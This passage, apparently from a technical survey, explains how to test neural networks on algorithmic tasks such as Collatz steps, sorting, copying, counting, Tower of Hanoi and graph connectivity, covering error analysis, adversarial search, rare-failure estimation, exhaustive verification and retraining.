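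Charton and Narayanan trained 56 networks, one for each number base from 2 to 57, on about 300 million examples each. Accuracy ranged from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in base 24. The network for base 27 got 71.4% right. About a quarter of its answers were even, although the correct answer is always odd. Most of these even answers were exactly 2, 4 or 8 times the correct answer, so the network had done the arithmetic correctly but halved too few times.

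This network could do up to three halvings after one odd step, two after two odd steps, and one after three or four. When an input needed more, the network did the most it had learned to do. For 53, this rule gives 10 instead of the correct 5. The probabilities of the loop lengths then determine how often each outcome should occur.

| Outcome in base 27 | Predicted by the rule | Measured |
|---|---|---|
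| Correct answer | 71.9% | 71.4% |
| Correct answer times a power of two | 21.9% | 21.6% |
| Other error, from inputs with five or more odd steps | 6.3% | 7.0% |

Of the power-of-two errors, 99.9% occurred on inputs that needed too many halvings, and 99% of the answers to such inputs were power-of-two errors. For most of the other errors, the network acted as if the input needed the longest first loop it had learned, followed by a single halving. These checks on individual inputs are needed because errors on quite different inputs could add up to the same overall shares.

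Across all the networks, a few patterns of this kind account for about 90% of the errors by one of Charton and Narayanan's estimates and 97% by another. The match is looser in even bases, where they count any answer within 0.1% of the correct answer multiplied by a power of two. In base 26, only 328 of 10,675 errors were exact multiples, while 6,004 were near misses. The rule therefore roughly explains the values these networks computed, but not every digit.

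Comparing bases also controls for tokenisation, because networks with different bases receive different tokens for the same number. The networks for bases 15 and 17 had almost the same accuracy, and when tested on the same 100,000 inputs, they had 16,955 failures in common. Independent errors would have produced only about 3,200. The way a number is written affects how many loop lengths a network learns, but it does not determine which inputs are hard.

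Another possible cause is that long loops are rare in training. Charton and Narayanan tested this by making all values of k from 1 to 16 equally common. Networks with odd bases then scored close to 0, and most of those with even bases did worse than before.

These networks also failed on inputs from the training distribution, so they had learned an incomplete algorithm rather than a shortcut. Predicting their wrong answers was still informative.

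### What looking inside adds

The Collatz study used only inputs and outputs, which cannot distinguish two procedures that always give the same answers. Intervening inside a network can sometimes distinguish them. For example, sorting networks that had all scored perfectly on random lists behaved differently when their second attention layer was removed.

In reverse order, the answer starts with 0s, followed by a single 1 and a copy of the remaining digits. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the reverse-order networks start copying when they detect a 1 in their own earlier output. To test this, they changed one of the 0s to a 1 while the network was writing. In 93.15% of cases, the network copied the remaining digits correctly from there, as predicted. In the others, it wrote more 1s and then went wrong.

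This is better evidence than an attention map, which Zhang and colleagues point out shows only correlation. The tester can also redirect attention or transplant a result from one run into another. For the tree task, Zhang and colleagues ran a network on a normal input and on one with a changed token. They then repeated the run on the changed input, but with one attention head's result taken from the normal run. The importance of that head is

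(score after the transplant − score on the changed input) / (score on the normal input − score on the changed input)

where the score is the network's preference for the original answer over the new one. If the scores are 4 on the normal input, −2 on the changed input and 1 after the transplant, the head restores half of the difference. This identified important heads but did not reveal the whole mechanism.

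A hypothesis that holds on the tested inputs may still fail on others. For example, a program that matches a network on 10,000 random inputs could differ from it on every input of a rare kind. The hypothesis may also fail for other networks. When Zhang and colleagues trained natural-order networks with smaller weight updates, a characteristic attention pattern disappeared, and the networks followed the reconstructed method less reliably on long numbers.

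### Controls for other causes

A tester who suspects a shortcut should also check for other causes. The table gives a control for each.

| Possible cause | Control | Result that supports this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenisation | rename or space out the symbols without changing the problem | the errors change with the tokens |
| Input length | compare with random inputs that have the same number of tokens | the model fails equally often on both |
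| Limited numerical precision | run the same weights with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers | the errors disappear or start at greater lengths |
| Attention spread over too many items | multiply the attention scores by a constant above 1 | the correct answer returns |
| Output limit | raise the limit or ask for the answer in parts | the model completes answers it had cut short |
| Badly specified task | solve every test input with ordinary code and reread the instructions | an input has no correct answer, or the instructions allow several |
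| Random slips in a correct method | run the same inputs several times | different inputs fail each time |
| Differences between seeds | train several networks that differ only in the seed | some networks fail and others do not |

Zhang and colleagues checked whether language models were relying on familiar notation for binary numbers by replacing the three symbols with unrelated letters. They asked GPT-4 to learn the task from ten examples. In one version of the test, it succeeded on the first attempt 45% of the time with the original symbols and 30% with the letters. The familiar notation may have helped a little, but GPT-4 failed more than half the time either way.

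The precision control tests the rounding argument about long runs of identical tokens. Like multiplying the attention scores, it requires access to the weights. If the correct item's attention score is 3 higher than each of 20 others, it gets exp(3) / (exp(3) + 20), or about 50%, of the attention. Doubling all the scores raises this to 95%. If a shortcut directs attention to the wrong item, doubling the scores usually makes the model more confident in its wrong answer.

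A tester without access to the weights can label the items to make them easier to tell apart. Raju and Netrapalli had Gemini 2.5 Flash multiply numbers written as polynomials, so that 7869 became 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9 and each digit had its own power of x. With this prompt, the model did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt. This fits their view that attention to irrelevant digits causes the errors, but it does not isolate the cause, because the new prompt also changed the tokens and the method of multiplication.

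*To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) describes Mamba networks trained on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with up to 8 disks and tested with more. With 12 disks, token accuracy was always at least 99.75%, but the share of completely correct solutions varied with the seed.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

A dispute in 2025 showed that an output limit or an impossible task can easily be mistaken for a failure of the model. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

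Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and their accuracy then fell to almost zero. Giving them the algorithm did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked problem-solving abilities that generalise beyond a certain complexity.

Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the tests were at fault. One objection was that, at about ten tokens per move, an output limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks but not 13. Some models also stopped early and wrote that they were doing so to keep the answer short. When Lawsen instead asked models to write a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, several did so with very high accuracy, although the number of trials was small.

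The output limit cannot explain most of the failures. A nine-disk Tower of Hanoi solution takes only about 5,100 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that accuracy collapsed well before the limit. Lawsen suggests instead that models stop before reaching it, but that would leave a correct, unfinished list, and Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. Asking for a program instead of a list of moves also changes the task. A correct program shows that a model can write down a famous algorithm, which it has probably seen many times, but not that it can carry it out.

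Lawsen correctly objected that the original tests of another puzzle, River Crossing, included unsolvable cases and counted them as failures. In this puzzle, actors and their agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped these cases, as well as Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They kept their conclusion because the models already failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

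Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for a few Hanoi moves at a time, so no answer came near the output limit, but the model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. In River Crossing, they used only solvable cases. The model reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four but struggled with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty.

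*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) avoids both disputed conditions by using only the Tower of Hanoi, which always has a solution, with at most eight disks. These reruns show that the models had real difficulty with the puzzle, but not whether they lacked the algorithm or made mistakes carrying it out. The reruns are also weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

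### Random slips or a missing algorithm

A model might follow a correct method and occasionally slip, just as people who know how to copy make mistakes when they copy a thousand identical letters. A slip still violates the specification, but distinguishing it from a shortcut matters when deciding what the model has learned and how to fix the failure.

Small random errors can add up to what looks like a sudden collapse. *Faith and Fate* (2023) argued that compounding errors make transformers fail rapidly as problems grow. In the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. If a model has learned the whole method but gets each move wrong with probability 0.5%, it solves 86% of puzzles with five disks, 28% with eight and 0.6% with ten.

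However, a constant error rate does not fit Apple's results well. If a model solves 95% of five-disk puzzles, its error rate is about 0.17% per move. At that rate, it would make a mistake within the first 40 moves of a puzzle only about 6% of the time. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40, so the error rate over the same number of moves must have been much higher in the larger puzzle.

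Shojaee and colleagues tested the slip explanation by setting DeepSeek-R1's temperature to zero, so that it always chose the most likely token. The model still failed at eight disks, and it did slightly better with random sampling, solving 18.2% of puzzles of that size. This rules out random token choice as the main cause, but not small errors in attention, which can make the wrong token the most likely one even at temperature zero.

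Raju and Netrapalli suspect that models fail because errors accumulate. They asked models for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle, gave them a simple rule for choosing each disk, and shuffled the disks' labels so that the models could not recite a memorised solution. Accuracy fell with the number of moves as their law for accumulating errors predicts, but the good fit does not prove that accumulating errors were the cause.

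Running a model again on the same inputs is a more direct test. Suppose the model fails on 10% of inputs. If the failures are random, the model has a 10% chance of failing again on an input it failed on once, but if a shortcut causes them, it should fail on that input almost every time.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on single Hanoi moves in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They gave GPT-4.1 mini the strategy and the current position of the disks, and asked only for the next move and the resulting position. In two runs over the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, no step failed both times. The error rate also stayed about the same as the number of disks grew, so these errors look like slips.

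They then solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single error. For each move, they collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other, and they discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted. If the correct answer has probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the correct one wins the vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)³)

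If the model's chance of answering a step correctly is p = 0.999, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves. With p = 0.4, the correct answer wins only 23% of the time, which is worse than not voting. Voting therefore removes occasional errors but reinforces an error that the model makes more often than not. Even in this experiment, a few steps failed repeatedly, and one took 18 rounds of voting.

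This success does not show that the model could have solved the puzzle in one long answer, because it never had to keep track of the disks over many moves. *LEAD* (2026) gives the model the strategy and has it write both the move and the new position at every step of a longer answer. A tester can then see whether the model chose the wrong move, or chose the right move but recorded the new position incorrectly.

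The failures in copying repetitive strings could also be slips, if repetition makes slips more likely, so a tester has to check whether those errors recur.

Repeated runs can be misleading when a model chooses its tokens at random, because its answers can vary even if it uses a shortcut. For example, a model that copies abababaa by context might follow aba with b two-thirds of the time and with a otherwise, because aba appears three times in the string and is followed by b twice. The tester can detect this kind of shortcut by comparing where the errors occur, since it causes errors only where the context is ambiguous.

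A nearly correct method can also fail every time on the same inputs. A sorting network that gives each 8 slightly too much attention could fail on every list with enough 8s, just as a shortcut would. Adding 8s one at a time would show how many it takes for the network to fail, but not whether to call the cause a shortcut or an inaccurate version of a general algorithm.

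## Searching for failing inputs and checking every input

Hand-built inputs expose only the failures that someone thought of. Bentley and McIlroy tested their sorting function on 2,520 arrays built from five troublesome patterns. Six years later, McIlroy's *A Killer Adversary for Quicksort* (1999) described a short program that made the same function take quadratic time.

The program constructs a bad array while the sort is running. The C library's qsort gets the order of any two items from a comparison function that the caller supplies, and never reads the values itself. In McIlroy's function, the items start without values. When qsort compares two such items, the function gives one of them a value higher than any it has given before. An item with a value always counts as smaller than an item without one.

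Quicksort compares one item, the pivot, with all the others. If the pivot gets a value early, nearly all the others don't have one yet, so they end up together on the high side. The table shows this for a simple Quicksort that always takes the first item as its pivot, sorting five items, A to E.

| Pass | Pivot and its new value | Items on the high side | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A = 0 | B, C, D, E | 4 |
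| 2 | B = 1 | C, D, E | 3 |
| 3 | C = 2 | D, E | 2 |
| 4 | D = 3 | E | 1 |

E gets the remaining value, 4. The sort has compared every pair, and the finished array, [0, 1, 2, 3, 4], is already in order. A sorted array is the well-known worst case for that choice of pivot, and the method found it without any information about how the sort chooses its pivot.

The method forces a function that takes the middle item as its pivot to make n²/4 comparisons, or 2.5 billion for 100,000 items. Bentley and McIlroy's function chooses its pivot more carefully, but it still needed about 0.088n² comparisons, or 880 million, about 500 times as many as with even splits. The method also works on a Quicksort with random pivots, because it assigns values to the items after the sort has chosen its pivots. However, the finished array may not slow the next run, which will choose different pivots.

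An input that is bad for one program can also be bad for another. According to research!rsc's *Killing Quicksort* (2008), the GNU C library's Quicksort becomes quadratic on the same kind of array as the middle-item version. But the method is specific to Quicksort. Against insertion sort, it forced only n − 1 comparisons, the fewest possible.

### Search guided by a network's scores

A transformer never asks for a comparison, so a tester cannot steer it in this way. But it does compute a score for every possible next token, and these scores show how close it is to a mistake. Let

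margin = score of the correct token − highest score of any other token

A negative margin means the model picks a wrong token. To search for a failing list, the tester measures the margin at every output position under teacher forcing and records the smallest. The tester then changes one number in the list, recomputes the correct answer, and runs the model again. The tester keeps the change if the smallest margin has fallen and usually undoes it otherwise. Starting from many different lists helps, because a search can get stuck on a list where no single change lowers the smallest margin. The loss on the correct answer can guide the search instead of the margin.

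A tester with access to the weights can also compute a gradient, which estimates the effect of every possible replacement at once. These estimates are approximate, especially in sorting, where changing one number also changes the correct answer, so the tester still has to run the model on each promising list.

A search can also work without scores. In *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, Welleck, West and colleagues (2021) tested a six-layer transformer that other researchers had trained to integrate formulas. On three standard test sets, at least one of its ten best candidate answers was correct for 95.6% to 99.6% of problems. The search program altered formulas at random, kept those the transformer got wrong, and grouped them by similarity. It then continued from the best formulas in each group so that the failures would vary. Answers were easy to check because differentiating a correct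 integral gives back the original formula.

The program started from a few simple polynomials and collected 1,000 failures. The network correctly integrated 2x⁴² + 21 but failed on 2x⁴² + 22. It also failed on some constants, such as −104, whose integral is −104x.

Even a thousand such failures do not show how common failures are, because the program was looking for them. A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. The rule of three does not apply, since the inputs are not a random sample, and the scores may not change as the inputs get closer to failing. For example, a model that counts correctly only up to five copies could be just as confident at five as at two.

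### Estimating the probability of a rare failure

Importance sampling turns a search into an estimate of how often a model fails. The tester draws inputs from a new distribution in which failures are common, and then corrects for having done so. If p(x) is the probability of input x in the original distribution, q(x) is its probability in the new one, and e(x) is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a correct one, then

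failure rate = the average of e(x) · p(x)/q(x) over inputs drawn from q

Suppose a model reads ten random digits and fails whenever eight or more of them are 3s. This happens about once in 2.7 million lists, so a test of 10,000 lists would almost certainly miss it. The tester instead draws each digit so that it is a 3 with probability 0.8, and the other nine digits share the remaining 0.2 equally. A list with k 3s then has the weight

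p(x)/q(x) = (0.1/0.8)ᵏ · (0.1/0.0222…)¹⁰⁻ᵏ = (1/8)ᵏ · 4.5¹⁰⁻ᵏ

| Number of 3s | Share of the new lists | Weight of each failure | Share × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | 32.2% | no failure | 0 |
| 8 | 30.2% | 1.21 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.65 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 9 | 26.8% | 3.35 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.09 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10 | 10.7% | 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.001 × 10⁻⁷ |

The last column adds up to 3.74 × 10⁻⁷, the true failure rate. With 1,000 lists, the estimate would typically be within about 5% of this figure. Ordinary random sampling would need about 1.2 billion lists to be as precise.

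The method works this well only because the new distribution gives more weight to the digit that triggers the failures. If the model also failed on lists with eight or more 5s, the true failure rate would double, but the tester would almost never draw such a list and would report about half the true rate.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used the model's gradients to choose the new distribution. They estimated how often transformers with one, two and four layers would give a particular token the highest score on random inputs. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to establish the true probabilities, which lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs.

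One method raises the probability of tokens that tend to increase the target's score, but it draws the token at each position separately. It can therefore miss an output that appears only when two positions hold the same token. A second method searches by changing one token of an input at a time, so it can find such combinations. The second method did better on the larger models, and the first did better on the smaller ones.

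Both methods have to find inputs that produce the rare output. Wu and Hilton also tried to estimate its probability without finding any such inputs. They collected the vectors from which the model computes its final scores, split each vector into two uncorrelated parts, and combined every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real vectors into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token.

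This method assumes that the two parts are independent, which uncorrelated parts need not be. It was also less accurate than importance sampling in these tests. But such a method could work where a search is hopeless. For example, a cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input for a chosen output, but we can easily estimate the output's probability by treating the function as random.

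In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out that Wu and Hilton's comparison adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which a tester would not have in practice. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest outputs because it had found no example. The method that recombines vectors avoided zeros but tended to give estimates that were too high.

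Parulekar and Liu propose multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. A probability of one in a million, for example, is the product of six probabilities of one in ten. At each stage, the program keeps the samples closest to the rare output, copies them, and varies the copies without letting them fall below the level already reached. Their version varies the model's internal vectors instead of its inputs. Its estimates were less biased than the older method's but varied more from token to token. The older method's high estimates scored better under a rule that heavily penalizes underestimates.

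These studies estimate the probability of one particular token, but in sorting or copying the correct token changes with the input. Importance sampling handles this easily because the tester can check every sampled answer. The methods based on internal vectors would need changes because an artificial vector has no input that the tester could use to work out the right answer.

### A counting program that could not answer seven

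If a program allows few enough inputs, a tester can check them all. Lee and colleagues did this for several Transformer Programs, which are small transformers that convert into readable Python. Their histogram program, which labels each element with the number of times it appears, had a full-sequence accuracy of 100% on its sampled test set. But when the input was seven copies of 4, it output 6 at every position.

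The Python code shows that the program counted all seven copies correctly. Its last step then chose an answer from a fixed set of labels taken from the training data, which ran only from one to six because no training example had required a seven. This is unsurprising, because seven values drawn at random from six symbols are all equal in only one of every 46,656 lists on average. Even if all of the roughly 20,000 training examples had contained seven values, there would have been a 65% chance that none of them required a seven.

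Lee and colleagues found the failure with Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. They translated the program's operations and weights into such conditions and added two more: the input must be allowed, and the output must break the specification. Any solution is a possible counterexample. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the program is correct on all inputs of that length, provided the translation is accurate. If the solver runs out of time, a counterexample may still exist.

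To guard against errors in the translation, the search ran the extracted Python program on each candidate counterexample and accepted only those the program got wrong. If the program's answer was correct, the search excluded that input and continued, for up to 20 attempts.

They then took a second histogram network, which had the same design but a different seed, and ran it on every list of one to seven values from six symbols. The number of such lists is

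6 + 6² + 6³ + 6⁴ + 6⁵ + 6⁶ + 6⁷ = 335,922

The network failed on 42 of them. It got all 6 lists with seven equal values wrong, and 36 of the 216 lists in which one value occurs exactly six times. (Six of these 216 lists have six elements. The other 210 have seven, since there are 6 choices for the repeated value, 5 for the other value and 7 for the other value's position.) The missing label cannot explain those 36 failures, because six was among the available answers.

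A random sample of 2,000 lists would miss all 42 failures with probability

(1 − 42/335,922)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78

A tester would need about 24,000 random lists for a 95% chance of catching at least one failing list. That chance also depends on how the tester chooses lengths. Most of the 335,922 lists have seven elements. If the tester first picked a length from 1 to 7 at random, long lists would be less common, and a sample of 2,000 would miss every failure at least 92% of the time.

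### Verdicts on the other tasks

Lee and colleagues looked for counterexamples on all nine of their tasks, and found at least one on every task except double histogram.

| Task | Result | Example of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram | first program fails; five retrained networks pass on all 335,922 lists | 4 4 4 4 4 4 4 gives six everywhere |
| Sorting | first program fails; one of five retrained networks passes on all 19,530 lists | 3 3 3 3 3 3 gives 1 3 3 3 3 3 |
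| Double histogram | no failure on lists of up to seven values | none |
| Reversal | fails on lists of three values | 3 1 3 gives 3 3 3 |
| Frequency ranking | fails on lists of two or more values | 1 3 4 3 4 4 4 gives 4 1 1, not 4 3 1 |
| Dyck 1 and Dyck 2 | fail on strings of 15 brackets | an invalid string gets the label "incomplete" |
| Addition | fails on two-digit numbers | 19 + 22 gives 31 |
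| Addition with hints | fails on two-digit numbers | 9 + 99 gives 107 |

The reversal program had a full-sequence accuracy of 99.79%, yet it failed on a list of three values. Its five symbols can form only 125 lists of that length, so a tester could have run all of them almost instantly.

The first sorting program also had a perfect score on its sampled test. Five sorting networks trained on ordinary random lists each failed on between 4 and 20 of the 19,530 possible lists of up to six values. After several changes to the training data, one network passed on every list, the only success in about 30 training runs. If the test had used only a sample of lists, picking the best of 30 networks would make a perfect score less convincing, because that network might have been lucky in which lists were drawn. Checking every list rules out such luck for this network, but it provides almost no evidence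 about whether the same training would work again.

For double histogram, the solver took about 100 minutes to rule out failures on lists of six values and did not finish checking lists of seven within eight hours. So Lee and colleagues instead ran the program on all 279,936 lists of seven values.

Running every input soon becomes impossible too, because each extra element multiplies the number of possible lists by the number of possible values. A sorter for ten whole numbers from 1 to 100 has 10²⁰ possible inputs. At a million lists per second, checking them all would take about 3 million years.

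Designing a network to convert into readable code can also make it less accurate. *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), which introduced these networks, compared them with standard transformers on longer inputs and larger vocabularies. In the hardest setting, they were more than 50 percentage points less accurate.

### Proofs about ordinary transformers

Understanding how a network works can reduce the number of cases to check. For example, if a tester could prove that the order of the input never affects a sorter's answer, they would only have to check about 4 × 10¹³ collections of ten numbers instead of all the 10²⁰ lists.

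In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use this idea to prove minimum accuracies for very small but otherwise ordinary transformers. They trained 151 networks from different seeds to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has one attention layer with a single head and no feed-forward part. It gives larger numbers much more attention and copies the number that gets the most. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4 on average.

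There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. Gross and colleagues prove that most of them need no separate check. If such a network is correct on certain lists that contain only the maximum, the last number and one other value, it is also correct on lists that mix several other values. For instance, checking lists such as [5, 5, 40, 12] and [9, 9, 40, 12] is enough to cover [5, 9, 40, 12]. This resembles the 0-1 principle for comparison networks, where correctness on lists with few distinct values also guarantees correctness on the rest. But the proof relies on the network's simple one-layer design.

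Faster proofs group similar lists together and assume the worst for each group. The table compares the three approaches.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check lists with at most three distinct values | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group similar lists | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about 4 million times less computation than running every list, but it guarantees only 95.3% accuracy for networks that are 99.92% accurate. The guarantee is also for average accuracy over all lists, so it would still hold if a network failed on all 64 lists of four equal numbers. It therefore cannot replace a test on structured inputs.

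The shorter proofs lose accuracy because they replace parts of the network with simpler approximations. Each approximation introduces a small error, and the proof has to allow for all the errors combining in the most harmful way. The errors mostly do not combine this way in the real network, but proving this can require the calculations that the shorter proof was meant to avoid. When Gross and colleagues approximated each weight matrix separately, the worst-case error was so large that the proof gave no useful guarantee.

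Later studies extended the approach to other small networks. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Their proof method ran three times faster than checking every pair and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Two earlier explanations of the same kind of network yielded no useful guarantee, which suggests that the explanations were incomplete. A low guarantee can reveal gaps in an explanation even when the network works well.

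Researchers have had to write these proofs by hand for each network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate them with crosscoders, which break down a network's internal vectors into simpler features across several layers. The method gives useful bounds for single layers but not yet for a whole model, because its error terms are too large.

The difficulty appears even in the tiny networks of *AlgZoo*, a collection from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). One network with ten weights finds the smaller of two numbers. Researchers divided its possible inputs into a few regions and used them to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so this method does not work for larger networks. The largest network that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 weights.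 Attempts to fully explain a network with 432 weights, which locates the second-largest of ten numbers, have not succeeded.

Another approach is to rebuild the network in a form that a solver can handle. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, did this with a language model about the size of GPT-2. The task was to choose the right closing quotation mark, single or double. Somani replaced some attention heads with short programs and proved that a small circuit in the rebuilt model chooses correctly on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed set. The proof does not apply to the original model, and it covers only the choice between the two marks. Somani also reports that the circuit fails on a prompt outside the set.

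In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) developed automatic checks for programs in C-RASP, the counting language used to study length generalisation. A tester could draw a conclusion about a trained network from such a check only by also showing that the network and the program agree on every allowed input.

When a check finds no failures, that result holds only for the lengths and symbols it covered. The double histogram program passed the check on lists of up to seven values, but its training data included lists of eight, which nobody checked. The five retrained histogram networks were correct on every list of up to seven values, but their largest answer label is seven, so none could answer correctly for eight copies of the same value.

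## Retraining or redesigning the model and testing it again

Suppose a model counts copies of a number correctly up to five but fails on six. The usual remedy is to add lists with six copies to the training data and train again. If the new model passes on six copies, it may have learned to count, or it may have learned only one more case and still fail on seven. Testing it on more lists with six copies can't distinguish these possibilities, because the training data now contains similar lists.

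The tester has to keep some cases out of the new training data to check whether the model has learned more than the added cases. For example, if the model trains on lists with six and eight copies of an element, the tester can use lists with seven and nine. The tester can also test the repair with longer inputs, more seeds, and kinds of structure that are absent from training.

*Teaching by Failure* (Vejendla, 2025) automates the usual remedy of retraining a model on its failures. At each step, a program uses the current model to help generate varied problems, finds the wrong answers with ordinary code, and trains the model further on data enriched with these failures. On a set of tasks that included addition and sorting, this extended the range of lengths the model could handle up to 30 times further than ordinary training did. But such a loop can repair only the kinds of failure it generates,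 so the final test needs inputs from another source.

### Counting, sorting and ranking after retraining

Lee and colleagues retrained their histogram networks after finding that the first program could not output "seven". They built 45% of the new examples to contain high counts. In 60% of these, all values were equal, and in the rest, one value filled at least half the list. All five retrained networks, each from a different seed, were correct on all 335,922 lists of one to seven values.

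This answers the question for these five networks on that domain, but not for the training method in general. If the method works for a fraction p of seeds, five runs all succeed with probability p⁵, which is about 5% when p is 0.55. Five successes therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the method works for more than about 55% of seeds.

The retrained program's scores also give some reason to doubt that it has a general way of turning counts into answers. For seven copies of 4, it computes the count, 7, and the sum of the counts at all seven positions, 49. The count alone favours the answer "six", but the sum reverses this by adding 193 points to "seven" and 103 to "six". These weights give the right answer for every list in the domain, but they show no sign of a rule that would also work on longer lists.

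The same remedy, training with extra repetition, made sorting worse. Lee and colleagues tried six versions of it, with five random seeds each, and tested every network on all 19,530 lists of up to six values.

| Training data | Failures per network | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random lists | 4 to 20 | 11.0 |
| 15% lists with high counts | 31 to 262 | 101.4 |
| 30% lists with high counts | 16 to 579 | 229.8 |
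| 45% lists with high counts | 33 to 76 | 47.8 |
| 30% lists resembling the remaining failures | 13 to 67 | 33.6 |
| Varied random lists without duplicates, plus 30% hard lists | 0 to 68 | 15.0 |
| Varied random lists without duplicates, plus 50% hard lists | 1 to 22 | 11.6 |

With the 45% recipe, all five networks sorted every list of six equal values, as intended. However, the average number of failures more than quadrupled, and a tester who retested only those lists would have thought the repair had worked. Lee and colleagues suspect that repeated copies of the hard examples displaced other lists from the training data. This is plausible, because only 30 lists in the whole domain consist of a single value. The one network without failures came from a recipe that left another network with 68 failures. The same seed gave 14 failures when the share of hard lists rose to 50%.

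Frequency ranking shows that an improvement can be hard to interpret. The task is to list the distinct values from most to least frequent, with ties in order of first appearance. Many failures involved ties, so Lee and colleagues aimed for 40% of the training inputs to have at least three values tied for the highest count. Full-sequence accuracy rose from 16.45% to 57.60%. But both the old and new programs failed on the input 1 3 4 3 4 4 4, whose correct ranking is 4 3 1. The old program gave 4 4 1 and the new one gave 4 1 1.

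Both programs count correctly on this input but make an error when they turn the counts into an answer. In the new program, the correct count of two 3s lowers the score for "3" by 8.1 points and raises the score for "1" by 2.1. The final scores for the second place are 13.771 for "1", 13.766 for "4" and 9.036 for "3", so the new program came within 0.005 points of repeating the old mistake. The input contains no tie, so the added examples did not target it directly.

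The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the added ties because several other things changed too. The new recipe used 100,000 examples instead of 20,000, left out inputs with one or two values, and had slightly larger vectors. The two programs also came from different seeds, and the new test set contained more ties than the old one. Even the effect of using more data is hard to predict, since in a separate comparison on this task, raising the number of ordinary examples from 20,000 to 50,000 lowered average token accuracy from 81.8% to 69.2%. To isolate the effect of ties, the tester would train the same design from the same seeds with and without added ties, keep the number of examples equal, and run both sets of networks on the same test.

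### Copying new kinds of string, but not longer ones

Wen and colleagues' small transformers could not reliably copy imbalanced strings after training on uniformly random ones, so the researchers trained new networks on strings of 1 to 100 symbols with varying degrees of imbalance. For each string, they set the probability of one symbol to one of seven values between 0.05 and 0.95, so some strings were evenly mixed and others consisted almost entirely of one symbol.

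The new networks copied almost perfectly within these lengths, even on recursive strings. Those were absent from training, so the networks had learned more than the structure in the added examples. But they failed on longer strings with all four standard ways of handling position that Wen and colleagues tried. Retesting only on new structures would not have revealed this failure. The Neural GPU had a similar limit after training on carries of up to 20 steps.

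The limit also appeared in a language model with 1.4 billion parameters and the usual rotary encoding. Wen and colleagues trained it on web text and then on imbalanced strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. It copied 99.6% of imbalanced strings correctly at a test length of 1K, 26.8% at 2K and none at 4K.

### When harder examples teach the shortcut

Training on harder examples can make such limits worse, as Ye, Fu and colleagues show in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (first posted October 2025, revised February 2026).

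A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. The network has to determine whether a path of edges connects each pair of nodes. The input is a table A with a row and a column for each node. An entry is 1 if its row and column represent the same node or two nodes joined by an edge, and 0 otherwise. The output is a table of the same size, and it counts as correct only if every entry is right.

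Multiplying the table by itself solves the problem. The entry for nodes i and j in Aᵏ is the number of walks of k steps from i to j, where a step may stay in place. This entry is positive exactly when the two nodes are at most k edges apart. For example, in a chain a–b–c, the entry for a and c is 0 in A but 1 in A², which counts the walk through b. A high enough power therefore has a positive entry for every connected pair and 0 for all the others.

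Ye and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on a billion random 20-node graphs, in which each possible edge was present with probability 0.08. The networks got almost every new graph of this kind right, but they failed on nearly all graphs made of two separate chains of ten nodes and on nearly all graphs made of two separate cliques (groups in which every node has an edge to every other node).

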